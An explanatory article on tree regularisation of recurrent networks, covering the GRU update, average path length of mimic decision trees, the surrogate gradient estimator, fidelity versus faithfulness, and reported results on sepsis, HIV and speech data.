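# Training recurrent networks to be interpretable: tree regularisation and game-theoretic measures of feature contribution

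## Recurrent networks, decision trees and what counts as explaining a prediction

A recurrent neural network, or recurrent network, is a machine-learning model that reads a sequence one step at a time and passes a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state acts as a memory, so a prediction at one step can depend on everything that came before. Engineers have used recurrent networks on speech, text, share prices and hospital records. But people cannot readily inspect the memory, so they cannot easily tell why the network made a particular prediction.

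Researchers have tried several ways to make recurrent networks easier to interpret. Tree regularisation penalises the network during training for the size of the decision tree needed to copy it. Other methods train the network to agree with simple local models, or divide its output among its inputs using Shapley values, which follow a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among the players who earned it. All of these methods produce explanations that a person can read, but it is much less certain that the explanations describe what the network does.

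In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) worked with the records of 11,786 intensive-care patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records contained 35 hourly vital signs and lab results, such as breathing rate and blood oxygen, and covered 15 hours on average. Each hour, their network produced five probabilities, including one for the patient's need for mechanical ventilation. A doctor who sees a ventilation probability of 0.8 will want to know which readings produced it and whether a slightly better oxygen value would have changed it.

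### The hidden state and the GRU

The network in that study was a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a design that Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced for translating between languages. Write $x_t$ for the readings at hour $t$ and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that hour. The update runs in four steps:

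$$r_t = \sigma(V_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$z_t = \sigma(V_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(V_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

The $V$s and $U$s are tables of weights learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$, a proposed new state. The update gate $z_t$ then mixes the old state with the candidate, and the closer its value is to 1, the more of the old state is replaced. Cho and colleagues attach $z_t$ to the old state instead, so in their paper a value near 1 means "keep", and anyone comparing implementations should check which convention the code follows. The network turns the state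 into a probability, $\hat y_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t)$, where $w$ is another list of weights.

Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 0.8, its candidate is −0.4 and its update gate is 0.25. The new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. If the gate stayed at 0.25, about 6% of the original value would carry over directly after ten hours. With the gate at 0.01, about 90% would. A GRU can therefore retain some information for a whole stay while losing other information within a few hours.

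This also makes the model hard to follow. The network recomputes the gates each hour from the current readings and the entire previous state, so the same oxygen value can matter a lot for one patient and hardly at all for another, depending on what happened earlier. A reading from hour 2 goes through thirteen more updates before the prediction at hour 15. Nobody assigns a meaning to any entry of the state. The largest GRU that Wu and colleagues trained on the sepsis data had 100 state entries and 41,400 parameters. Its weight tables alone require 40,500 multiplications per hour of data, or roughly 600,000 for an average stay.

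### Decision trees and simulability

A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no tests. Wu and colleagues give a very small example from a synthetic task with 14 yes-or-no inputs at each step. They trained a GRU on the task with a strong penalty on tree size, then looked at the tree that reproduced its predictions. With inputs numbered from zero, the tree tests in turn whether input 0 is on, input 3 is on and input 4 is off. It gives a positive prediction if all three answers are yes, and stops with a negative prediction at the first no.

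When the inputs are continuous, each test compares one input with a threshold, such as whether the breathing rate is above 30 a minute. On a chart of breathing rate against blood oxygen, each test draws a line parallel to an axis, so the splits are called axis-aligned, and the tree divides the chart into rectangles. It takes a staircase of many small splits to approximate a slanted boundary, where the oxygen level that triggers a warning shifts gradually with the breathing rate. Two networks of equal accuracy can therefore need trees of very different sizes.

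The three-test tree is attractive for its simulability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) wrote that a person given the input and the model's parameters should be able to "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He conceded that "reasonable" is subjective and that a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also noted that the size of a whole tree may grow much faster than the length of one pass from its root to an answer. Wu and colleagues chose to measure the length of a pass, averaged over many inputs (the average path length), on the grounds that a tree with short paths for most patients should not count as complex because a few odd cases need more tests.

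A list of important features contains less information than a decision tree. For the tree above, the list would be "inputs 0, 3 and 4". It would omit that input 4 has to be off and that all three conditions must hold together. The same list fits all 218 yes-or-no rules that depend on exactly those three inputs. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between explanation, which may just name features, and simulation, which needs both the features and a procedure that turns them into the output.

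### Explaining afterwards, or training for it

A post hoc explanation is one made after a model has been trained. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik produced one by fitting a decision tree to a trained network's predictions. Such a tree is called a mimic tree because it learns from the network's predictions rather than the true labels. Lipton points out that this approach doesn't reduce accuracy, since the network is unchanged. But according to Wu and colleagues, ordinary training doesn't push a network towards a decision boundary that a small tree could trace, so a mimic tree small enough to be useful to the doctor has to oversimplify.

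The alternative is to shape the network during training. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) train a network to stay close to simple local models. Their paper, *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling*, describes the method as an intermediate regime between models with a restricted form and explanations after the fact. The description also fits tree regularisation. The ward still runs the network, with its thousands of parameters, and the mimic tree is a separate object that approximates it. Training of this kind makes a good approximation more likely, which is useful, but it does not turn the network into a tree.

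Some would therefore discard the network altogether. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, and that high-stakes decisions should rest on models that are interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that someone still has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, the weights by which some networks combine parts of their input. Researchers had read these weights as built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on that reading.

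### The premise of many equally good models

Training for interpretability only makes sense if some accurate network is also easy to copy. Wu and colleagues hoped that such a network exists because deep networks often have many solutions of similar accuracy, some of which might be easier to interpret.

Their own sepsis results lend this some support. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GRUs with 5 and 100 hidden entries both scored about 0.88 on ventilation. But the average number of tests in the mimic trees, summed over all five outcomes, was about 45 for the small network and about 94 for the large one.

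*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides better evidence. It examined recurrent networks that predict kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. The researchers trained 15 networks, using three designs and five random seeds for each. All 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a standard measure of detecting uncommon events. When the researchers shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that do not bear directly on the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts across the networks. Two networks that differed only in their random seed reacted very differently, and most of their flipped decisions occurred at different moments. In a preliminary follow-up, a network trained without any time stamps predicted just as well on ordinary test data.

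So equally accurate recurrent networks can rely on different things, and constraining what they rely on may not reduce their accuracy. The premise also requires that one of these networks be simple, which does not follow. Rudin argued cautiously in 2018 that if a large and varied set of models fits the data about equally well, the set probably contains a simple one. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) is more confident, but she ties the argument to noise. When the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, many models tie for best, and simple functions can often replace the complicated ones among them. She expects the effect to be weaker where the input determines the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. Predicting whether a patient will need a ventilator seems noisy, probably more so than identifying which sound a speaker has just made.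 Her evidence also comes largely from tabular data and from simple models used on their own, so it may not carry over to a recurrent network and its mimic tree.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they had assumed an accurate and simulable solution exists, and that "for many domains, this may not be true". The assumption is best treated as a hypothesis to test on each dataset. If accuracy drops as soon as the tree is small enough to use, that is evidence against the assumption, but it is not conclusive, because there may be a simple solution that training failed to find.

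### Prediction loss plus a penalty

In the training objective, the preference for simple networks appears as one extra term:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{n}\sum_{t} \mathcal{L}(y_{nt}, \hat y_{nt}) \;+\; \lambda\,\Psi(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $y_{nt}$ for the true label of patient $n$ at hour $t$ and $\hat y_{nt}$ for the predicted probability. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is larger for worse predictions. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the event happens and 2.3 if it does not. $\Psi$ is the penalty, and the regularisation strength $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the loss. At $\lambda = 0$, training minimises only the loss. If $\lambda$ is large enough, a penalty on tree size drives the network towards giving everyone the same answer, because a tree can reproduce that without any tests. The L1 and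 L2 penalties fit the same formula and increase with the size of the weights. They smooth the network's decision boundary but do not guarantee that a small tree can match it.

$\Psi$ can also penalise disagreement with a simple model. Lee and colleagues describe this as a "cooperative game" between two players, a complex predictor and a simple local model, which training brings into agreement. The phrase has a different meaning in work on Shapley values, such as *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) and *Explaining by Removing* (2020). There, the players are the inputs, and the game assigns a payoff to every coalition, meaning every subset of inputs treated as present.

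### Fidelity and faithfulness

AUC measures how well the network predicts, while fidelity measures how well the tree copies the network. Fidelity is the share of examples on which the two give the same prediction. For ventilation, Wu and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.90, so the tree and the network disagree on one test example in ten. But if a network predicts "no ventilation" in 90 hours out of 100, a tree with no splits that always predicts "no ventilation" also has a fidelity of 0.90.

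Faithfulness, the more demanding notion, is the degree to which an explanation describes what produces the network's output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also point out that treating fidelity as proof of faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

An invented example shows how that assumption fails. A network's hidden state stores whether blood oxygen was low two hours ago, and the network predicts ventilation whenever it was. The mimic tree tests only whether the breathing rate is high now. Because patients short of oxygen breathe fast, the two conditions are both true or both false in 960 of 1,000 hours of records. The tree's fidelity is therefore 0.96, even though it does not use the one reading that the network uses. If a sedative slows the breathing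 of a patient whose oxygen was low two hours ago, the network predicts ventilation and the tree does not.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved that even an explanation that matches a model on every input can mislead, because correlated inputs can stand in for one another. They then built a bail model that used race and gender, and an explanation of it that cited earlier jail terms instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw that explanation than when they saw the model itself. Rudin describes the opposite error, in which a rule based on race could imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history, and so wrongly suggest that the model uses race directly.

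No direct test of faithfulness exists. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, researchers have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is unattainable because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. For the one-test ventilation tree, that means checking its faithfulness separately for the sedated patients.

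## The tree penalty: how it is defined and how a network is trained with it

Tree regularisation uses the average path length (APL) of a mimic tree as the penalty Ψ in the training objective. The mimic tree is fitted to the network's predictions, so its APL depends on the network's weights θ. Wu and colleagues write this length as Ω(θ) and define it in three lines of pseudocode, but minimising it is much harder because fitting a decision tree has no gradient.

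### Computing the average path length

The calculation needs the network, a set of reference inputs and a minimum leaf size $h$, which is the smallest number of examples that may share an endpoint of the tree. Wu and colleagues compute the APL as follows:

1. Run the network on every reference input and turn each probability into a yes or a no, normally by checking whether it exceeds 0.5.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts these yes-or-no answers from the inputs.
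3. Send every reference input through the tree, count the tests it meets and take the average.

Computing the average path length (APL) doesn't require the true labels, so the reference inputs could come from unlabelled records, though Wu and colleagues take them from the training set. The choice of inputs affects the APL because it is an average over them. For example, if a tree has long paths only for sedated patients, its APL will be higher when the inputs come from a ward with more of these patients.

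The second step uses the standard tree-fitting routine in scikit-learn, a Python library. At each point in the tree, the routine compares possible splits and keeps the one that leaves the two resulting groups purest, as measured by the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of yes answers in a group. The impurity is 0 for a group with only one answer and 0.5 for an even mixture.

The three-test rule from the synthetic task gives a yes only if input 0 is on, input 3 is on and input 4 is off. Suppose each input is on half the time, independently of the others. Half of the examples fail the first test and stop there, a quarter stop after two tests, and the remaining quarter take all three:

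$$\text{APL} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.75$$

The actual tree in the paper is a little shorter. Of its 5,000 examples, 2,546 stop after one test, 1,744 after two and 710 after three, which gives an APL of 1.63. Input 3 is on in only 29% of the cases that reach it, so more of them stop early.

The same counts show that APL depends on the tree as well as on the rule. A tree that tested input 3 first would apply the same rule with about 1.43 tests on average, because 71% of examples would stop after that test. The routine picks one split at a time and does not search for the shortest tree, so the penalty may be based on a longer tree than the rule needs.

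Wu and colleagues penalised average path length (APL) rather than the number of nodes so that a few unusual cases would not make a tree count as complex. Suppose one tree classifies 95% of patient-hours with a single test and sends the rest through five more full levels. It contains 32 tests, but its APL is only 1.25. A tree with three full levels contains 7 tests and has an APL of 3. Penalising the number of nodes would favour the seven-test tree, although a doctor using it would have to work through three tests instead of one for 95% of patient-hours.

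The average can also make a tree look simpler than it is. A tree with ten full levels has an APL of 10 but contains 1,023 tests, far too many to audit in full. And if patients deteriorate during the unusual 5% of hours, the doctor will need the 31-test part of the tree for the hardest decisions.

Two settings limit the tree's size. One is pruning, which removes branches that do not improve agreement with the network on held-out examples. The other is $h$, the minimum number of examples at each endpoint. Wu and colleagues pruned their trees in the 2017 version, but the algorithm printed in the 2021 journal version has no pruning step and relies on $h$. They set $h$ to 1,000 for the speech and hospital data. They fitted the published sepsis trees to 100,852 patient-hours, so none of those trees could have more than 100 endpoints.

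Both settings make it less certain that a tree with short paths copies the network accurately. Wu and colleagues write that they fix the tree's accuracy setting so that it has to model the network well, but a minimum of 1,000 examples per endpoint cannot guarantee this, and the penalty has no term for fidelity. If the network's answers vary within groups smaller than 1,000 hours, the tree cannot represent the variation and its paths stay short. A falling APL can therefore mean that the network has become simpler, or that more of its behaviour varies within groups too small for the tree to separate. Anyone who trains with this penalty should also track fidelity.

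### Why the penalty has no gradient

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the objective, which is how fast the objective rises or falls as that weight changes. The prediction loss has such a slope because a small change in a weight slightly changes the predicted probabilities. But a small change usually leaves every probability on the same side of 0.5, so the yes-or-no answers, the tree and the APL stay the same. When further changes flip an answer, the routine may build the same tree again, or it may choose a new first test and change all the paths at once.

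APL therefore has zero slope with respect to the weights almost everywhere, with sudden jumps where the slope is undefined. Estimating the slope by nudging each weight in turn would take 41,400 calculations of APL for a single update of the largest sepsis network, and most would show no change. Wu and colleagues considered search methods that need no gradient, but kept gradient descent because it is fast and reliable for neural networks. This required replacing APL with a smooth function.

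### The path-length estimator

The replacement is a separate neural network, which the papers call the surrogate. It takes the main network's weights as input, never a patient's readings, and estimates the APL. This estimate is written $\hat\Omega(\theta)$. Because the surrogate is an ordinary neural network, its output changes smoothly with its input, so the estimate has a slope with respect to every weight of the main network.

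Wu and colleagues train the estimator on pairs, each consisting of one complete set of network weights $\theta_j$ and the true APL computed for it. They minimise the squared error over $J$ pairs:

$$\min_{\xi}\; \sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(\Omega(\theta_j) - \hat\Omega(\theta_j,\xi)\big)^2 + \epsilon\,\lVert \xi\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the estimator's own weights, and the $\epsilon$ term discourages large values of them. If the true APL is 6.0 and the estimate is 4.5, the pair adds 2.25 to the sum. The main network then takes steps of size $\eta$, using the estimator's slope in place of the missing one:

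$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \mathcal{L}(y_{nt},\hat y_{nt}) + \lambda\,\hat\Omega(\theta,\xi)\Big)$$

The estimator's weights stay fixed during this update. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by changing the estimator without shrinking the tree.

In their experiments, the estimator had one hidden layer of 25 units, and they trained it on 50 or 100 pairs at a time. Each unit needs a weight for every parameter of the main network, so a fully connected estimator for the 41,400-parameter sepsis network has just over a million weights. They describe the estimator as small and expect it to be much smaller than the main network in general, but it is smaller only in number of units.

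A hundred pairs cannot determine that many weights. They also differ from one another in at most 99 independent directions of a 41,400-dimensional space. In all the other directions, the estimator's slope comes from its random starting values and the $\epsilon$ term, not from any measured tree. So at best, the estimator predicts tree size accurately only near the weights that training has recently visited and along the directions in which training has been moving.

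### How the estimator fails

A larger estimator makes the shortage of data worse. When Wu and colleagues gave the estimator 100 hidden units, it overfitted, matching its training pairs but giving poor estimates for new weights. The estimator is needed only for new weights, since every update gives the main network weights that the estimator was not trained on.

The shortage of pairs is greatest at the start. Each update of the main network supplies only one new pair, so after ten updates there are ten pairs, all close together. Wu and colleagues add pairs from two other sources. They draw weights at random and compute the true APL for each draw, and they restart the unpenalised network from several random starting points and record its weights as it trains. The random draws take little computation, but they mostly describe networks that have learned nothing. The restarts give weights from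 networks that do predict, though these may be far from the main network's weights. In the journal version's parabola experiment, combining the extra pairs with retraining made the estimates follow the true APL much more closely. When Wu and colleagues later penalised several trees at once, they found that the extra pairs added more noise than signal, and used mixtures of recent weights instead.

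Later in training, the main network has moved away from its early weights, and the earlier relation between weights and APL may no longer hold. Wu and colleagues therefore periodically retrain the estimator using only pairs from a recent window, whose length they choose by trial. A shorter window excludes more outdated weights but leaves fewer pairs for training.

Pairs go stale faster at large learning rates, because even recent weights can describe a very different decision boundary from the current one. In the experiments with several trees, Wu and colleagues saw large learning rates cause "thrashing", in which the APL swung between high and low values while the estimator did little more than memorise the APL from the previous epoch (one pass through the training data). They also found that, unless they fixed its random seed, the tree-fitting routine could return different trees for the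 same weights, which gives the estimator contradictory training examples.

The basic check is to plot estimated and true APL together over training, as Wu and colleagues do for the parabola task. The comparison should use weights the estimator has not yet been trained on. It also needs a benchmark, because APL often changes slowly, so an estimator that always repeated the last measured value would look accurate on the plot while providing no gradient.

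A more direct test is to save the current weights, take a few steps using the penalty's gradient alone, and compute the true APL before and after. If the true APL does not usually fall, the regularisation is not working, however closely the two curves agree. The steps have to be large enough to flip some predictions, since otherwise the true APL will not change.

### The training loop

Putting the steps that Wu and colleagues describe together with these checks gives the following procedure:

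1. Choose the reference inputs, the minimum leaf size, the pruning rule and the tree-fitting seed. Keep them fixed for the whole run, so that the same weights always give the same APL.
2. Draw some random weight settings and train a few unpenalised networks from different starting points. Compute the true APL for each set of weights and store the pairs.
3. Fit the estimator to the stored pairs.
4. Update the main network on a batch of data, using the gradient of the prediction loss plus λ times the gradient of the estimated APL. Hold the estimator fixed.
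5. Record the new weights and compute their true APL, which means running the network on all the reference inputs and fitting a tree.
6. After a set number of updates, compare the estimates with the true values recorded since the last retraining. If they diverge, lower the learning rate or retrain more often.
7. Discard pairs that have fallen outside the recent window and retrain the estimator.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 until training ends. Then fit a final mimic tree and measure its APL and fidelity, and the network's AUC, on held-out data.
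9. Repeat the run for a range of λ, including zero.

On the speech and hospital data, Wu and colleagues trained for 300 epochs with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, using 100 pairs and retraining the estimator every 25 steps. When a network predicts several outcomes, the procedure fits one tree for each and adds up their path lengths. The sepsis network has five outcomes, so each stored pair requires five tree fits.

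### A test on a parabola

Wu and colleagues first tried the penalty on a two-dimensional problem. They scattered 500 points over the unit square (an appendix to the 2017 version gives 200) and labelled a point positive if it lay above the parabola $y = 5(x-0.5)^2 + 0.4$. To encourage overfitting, they flipped the labels of 10% of the points in a band near the curve. They held out 30% of the points for testing.

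The network was feedforward rather than recurrent, so it handled each input separately and kept no memory. Its hidden layers had 100, 100 and 10 units, far more than the task requires. Wu and colleagues trained it for 250 epochs with each of three penalties (L1, L2 and tree) at many strengths, then computed the APL of a mimic tree for every resulting network.

At average path lengths between 0 and 5, the tree-penalised networks had a higher AUC than the others, and the drawings of the boundaries show why. The boundary became rounder as the L2 penalty grew and more angular as the L1 penalty grew. At high strengths, both penalties made it too simple to predict well. The tree penalty produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical pieces, which a tree can copy with few tests.

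This task suits such boundaries well. The rectangle with $x$ between 0.24 and 0.76 and $y$ above 0.49 agrees with the true parabola on about 93% of the square and takes three tests to describe, with an APL of about 1.9. A diagonal boundary would have been harder because it needs a staircase of splits. The comparison also favours the tree penalty because it ranks networks by the quantity that only this penalty was designed to reduce. Still, the experiment shows that the method can work. Following the estimator's slope led training to networks with low true APL and useful predictions, which was far from certain given how little data the estimator has.

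The strengths λ in this experiment ranged from 0.01 to 15,000, and the larger values are puzzling. A network that outputs 0.5 for every point has a loss of about 0.69 per point, or 243 over 350 training points, and a tree can copy it with no tests. Any network with a decision boundary needs at least one test, so its penalty is at least λ. If λ is applied as in the formula, the best solution at any value above 243 is a network that gives every point the same output. Yet Wu and colleagues show boundaries for strengths of 700 and above, and describe the networks at high strengths as still able to predict well.

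Either their code scales the two terms differently, or training with the estimator did not reach the minimum of the stated objective, perhaps because the estimated slope is weak. In both cases, λ does not set a fixed trade-off between tests and accuracy. It has to be found by searching over several orders of magnitude, and a value that suits one dataset is a poor guide to the right value for another.

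### Running time

The penalty slows training mainly because computing each true path length requires a pass through the reference data and at least one tree fit. The time for a fit grows linearly with the number of inputs and slightly faster than linearly with the number of examples. Wu and colleagues report 15.3 microseconds for 1,000 examples with 10 inputs, but they probably meant milliseconds, since an ordinary processor could hardly sort the ten columns in that time.

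Wu and colleagues timed whole epochs on a single Intel Core i5 processor. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences, an epoch took 3,977 seconds with the tree penalty and 2,116 with an L2 penalty, a ratio of 1.9. On sepsis, their table lists 2,015 seconds with the tree penalty and 822 without, a ratio of about 2.5. Their conclusion that practical running times are less than twice those of the simpler penalty is therefore true for TIMIT but not for sepsis.

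Training for 300 epochs takes nearly 14 days on TIMIT with the penalty and just over 7 without it. On the sepsis data, it takes 7 days with the penalty and just under 3 without it. These times are for one value of λ on old hardware, and the TIMIT times are for a small network with 10 hidden entries. A modern machine would be much faster, but the ratio of training time with the penalty to training time without it could rise or fall, since graphics processors greatly speed up the network while the usual tree-fitting routine runs on the main processor.

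Retraining the estimator less often shortens training. Wu and colleagues give an average of 2,191 seconds per TIMIT epoch if the estimator is retrained once every 25 epochs, about 4% more than with the L2 penalty. This average includes the extra 1,861 seconds in only one epoch out of every 25. The same calculation would reduce the time for sepsis to about 870 seconds per epoch.

But this schedule conflicts with their description of the experiments, in which they retrain every 25 steps. With 3,697 training recordings in batches of 256, a TIMIT epoch has 15 steps. Retraining every 25 epochs would leave the estimator unchanged for about 375 updates, long enough for its training pairs to become badly out of date. The low computational overhead and the reported accuracy may therefore come from different schedules. Anyone who retrains every 25 epochs should check that the estimates still follow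 the true APL just before each retraining.

### What the tree receives at each step

A mimic tree needs a fixed list of inputs, and what goes on that list limits what the tree can explain.

Wu and colleagues appear to give the tree only the readings from the current step. In the 2017 appendix, they say only that they fit it to the input data and the predictions at the output node, but the printed trees give stronger evidence. The synthetic dataset has 100 sequences of 50 steps, and its trees are fitted to 5,000 examples, so each step counts as a separate example. Those trees test only inputs numbered 0 to 13, which are the 14 inputs of a single step. Similarly, the sepsis trees are fitted to 100,852 examples, about 14 for each of the 7,070 training patients, or one per hour. They test plain readings such as breathing rate, with no reference to an earlier hour.

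A tree of this kind cannot represent memory. Consider two invented patients with identical readings at hour 6:

| | Oxygen at hour 4 | Oxygen at hour 6 | Breathing rate at hour 6 | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | low | normal | 22 | ventilation | same answer for both |
| Patient B | normal | normal | 22 | no ventilation | same answer for both |

The network's hidden state differs between the two patients because of hour 4, so its outputs can differ. The tree receives the same hour-6 readings for both patients, so they reach the same endpoint. If the network's outputs do differ, the tree must fail to match the network's output for one of them. Adding more tests does not help, because no test on the hour-6 readings can tell the patients apart.

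The effect on training depends on the tree's settings. Real readings are rarely identical, so suppose that A and B differ slightly in an irrelevant value such as temperature. If the minimum leaf size is 1 and there is no pruning, the routine will split on temperature to separate them. With many such pairs, it adds many meaningless tests and the paths grow longer. The penalty then rises because the network uses its memory, and training can lower it by making the network discard that memory. In a GRU, this means update gates close to 1 and reset gates close to 0, so each new state depends on the current readings alone.

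With pruning, or a minimum leaf size of 1,000, the routine stops before it reaches the meaningless splits. The paths stay short, so the network can keep its memory with little or no increase in APL. The tree leaves that memory out of the explanation, and it appears only as lost fidelity. Some of the ventilation tree's disagreements with the network may come from memory and others from details too fine for the tree, but the fidelity of 0.90 does not distinguish them.

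A simple experiment could show whether the penalty reduced the network's use of memory. The experimenter would replace the earlier hours in each test record with those of another patient, keep the current hour, and count how many yes-or-no predictions change, first for a network trained at λ = 0 and then for one trained at the chosen λ. If the count is close to zero for both, a recurrent network was probably unnecessary for those decisions.

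The tree can also be given more inputs. Adding the readings from the previous two hours would give the sepsis tree 105 inputs instead of 35 and allow tests such as whether oxygen was low two hours ago. A doctor could still read the tree, but each fit would take roughly three times as much computation, and the inputs would cover only what the network remembers from the last two hours. Giving the tree the hidden state would cover everything the network remembers, but the tests would then use numbers that mean nothing to a doctor.

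### Matching decisions without matching scores

The first step of the APL calculation discards the network's probabilities and keeps only the yes-or-no answers. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, shows how much this can leave out. The paper distinguishes reproducing a tree's decisions after applying a threshold from learning a score close to the tree's own output of 0 or 1, two goals that experiments often merge.

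A model can make the same decisions as a tree while producing different outputs. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and a tree with one test answers yes when $x$ is above 0.5. A model whose score is $x$, with a threshold of 0.5, makes the same decisions. But its score rises in a straight line while the tree's output jumps from 0 to 1, and the two differ by 0.25 on average.

Kumar proves a more general result for networks with a single hidden layer, which may be infinitely wide. The proof uses a measure called Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total size of weights that such a network needs to represent a function. This measure is infinite for a tree because the tree's output jumps suddenly. Replacing each jump with a short ramp or an S-shaped curve generally leaves it infinite if the tree splits on more than one input. Blurring the whole function makes the measure finite,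 but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Matching only the tree's decisions is far easier. For any box-shaped region, Kumar constructs a smooth score with a finite measure that reaches the threshold only inside the box. A shallow network can therefore copy a tree's decisions perfectly without closely approximating the tree as a function.

These theorems do not cover recurrent networks, and Kumar does not study the tree penalty. The same point still applies, because any model that applies a threshold to a score can make the same decisions with many different scores. The tree penalty constrains only the decisions. If two patients reach the same endpoint of the ventilation tree and the network gives them probabilities of 0.52 and 0.97, the tree explains why both are above the threshold but not why they differ. That difference may matter more to a doctor with one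 free ventilator. The endpoint's percentage cannot replace these probabilities, because it records only how often the network predicted yes there. If the network always gives 0.55, the percentage will be 100%.

This also affects how to read a plot of AUC against APL. AUC depends on how the network ranks patients by probability, while APL depends only on which side of the threshold each probability falls. A network can therefore have a higher AUC than a small tree because of variation in its scores that the mimic tree does not describe. In an extreme case, if 3% of patients die and no predicted probability exceeds 0.4, every patient is predicted to survive and the APL is zero, although the network may rank the patients very well. In the synthetic experiments of Wu and colleagues, AUC instead fell towards chance as APL approached zero. For a rare outcome, it would still be sensible to lower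 the threshold and to report the range of probabilities at each endpoint of the tree.

Another way to train with a tree is to make the tree differentiable, which would remove the need for a million-weight estimator. Kumar lists several such models, including Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles from 2019 and GRANDE from 2024. They replace or approximate the hard tests so that gradient descent can adjust the splits. For example, a soft test for a breathing rate above 30 might give a patient at 31 a weight of 73% on the yes branch and 27% on the no branch. One could train a soft tree of fixed depth alongside the recurrent network and penalise the difference between their probabilities. The gradient would then reach the network through its predictions, and the penalty would cover the scores as well as the decisions.

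These models were built to make predictions themselves, so their success is only indirect evidence that they would work as a penalty on another network. Using a soft tree would also change the objective. Wu and colleagues let the tree grow and penalise its length, whereas a soft tree of fixed depth would limit the length in advance and penalise disagreement between the tree and the network. A person cannot easily simulate a soft tree, because every patient goes partly down every branch. Fixing this would require replacing the soft tests with hard ones after training and measuring fidelity again, since patients near a threshold could then get a different answer.

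## Results of tree-penalised recurrent networks on synthetic, speech and hospital data

In work published between 2017 and 2021, Wu and colleagues tested the tree penalty on four sequence tasks. One used synthetic data with a known rule, and the others used intensive-care records of sepsis, records of HIV treatment and recorded speech.

| Task | Sequences | Steps per sequence | Inputs per step | Yes-or-no outcomes | Test sequences |
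|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-and-noise | 100 | 50 | 14 | 1 | not reported |
| Sepsis | 11,786 | 15 on average | 35 | 5 | 294 |
| HIV | 53,236 | 14 on average | 40 | 15 | 7,986 |
| TIMIT speech | 6,303 | 614 on average | 26 | 1 | 1,681 |

"Beyond Sparsity: Tree Regularization of Deep Models for Interpretability" compares GRUs trained on each task with tree, L1 and L2 penalties at many strengths. It fits a decision tree to mimic each network, then plots the network's AUC against the tree's average path length (APL). It also includes standalone decision trees trained on the true labels. The paper concludes that the tree penalty makes networks easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power", but its appendix tables support a weaker conclusion.

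### The hospital and speech data

The sepsis records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. The five outcomes are death in hospital, death within 90 days, mechanical ventilation, and two based on the median and maximum dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

The reported number of test patients looks wrong. The 7,070 training, 1,769 validation and 294 test patients add up to only 9,133, whereas 2,947 test patients would complete the total of 11,786, so the last digit may have been dropped. If 15% of the test patients died, an AUC of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.045 with 294 patients, which is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring values of λ. With 2,947 patients, the standard error would be about 0.014.

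In the HIV data, each step covers four to six months and includes blood counts and viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. The outcomes include whether treatment suppressed the virus, whether CD4 immune cells fell to a dangerous level, and whether the patient had trouble taking the drugs as prescribed. In TIMIT, 630 speakers each read ten sentences. The network predicts at each step whether the speaker is making a stop sound such as "b" or "g", which is made by briefly blocking the flow of air.

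### A task with a known rule

The synthetic data come from two hidden Markov models, processes that move at random between hidden states and produce observations that depend on the current state. A "signal" process with five states produces inputs 0 to 6, and a separate "noise" process produces inputs 7 to 13, which are unrelated to the label. The label is yes when the signal process is in its first state and input 0 is on, but the network receives only the inputs, not the state.

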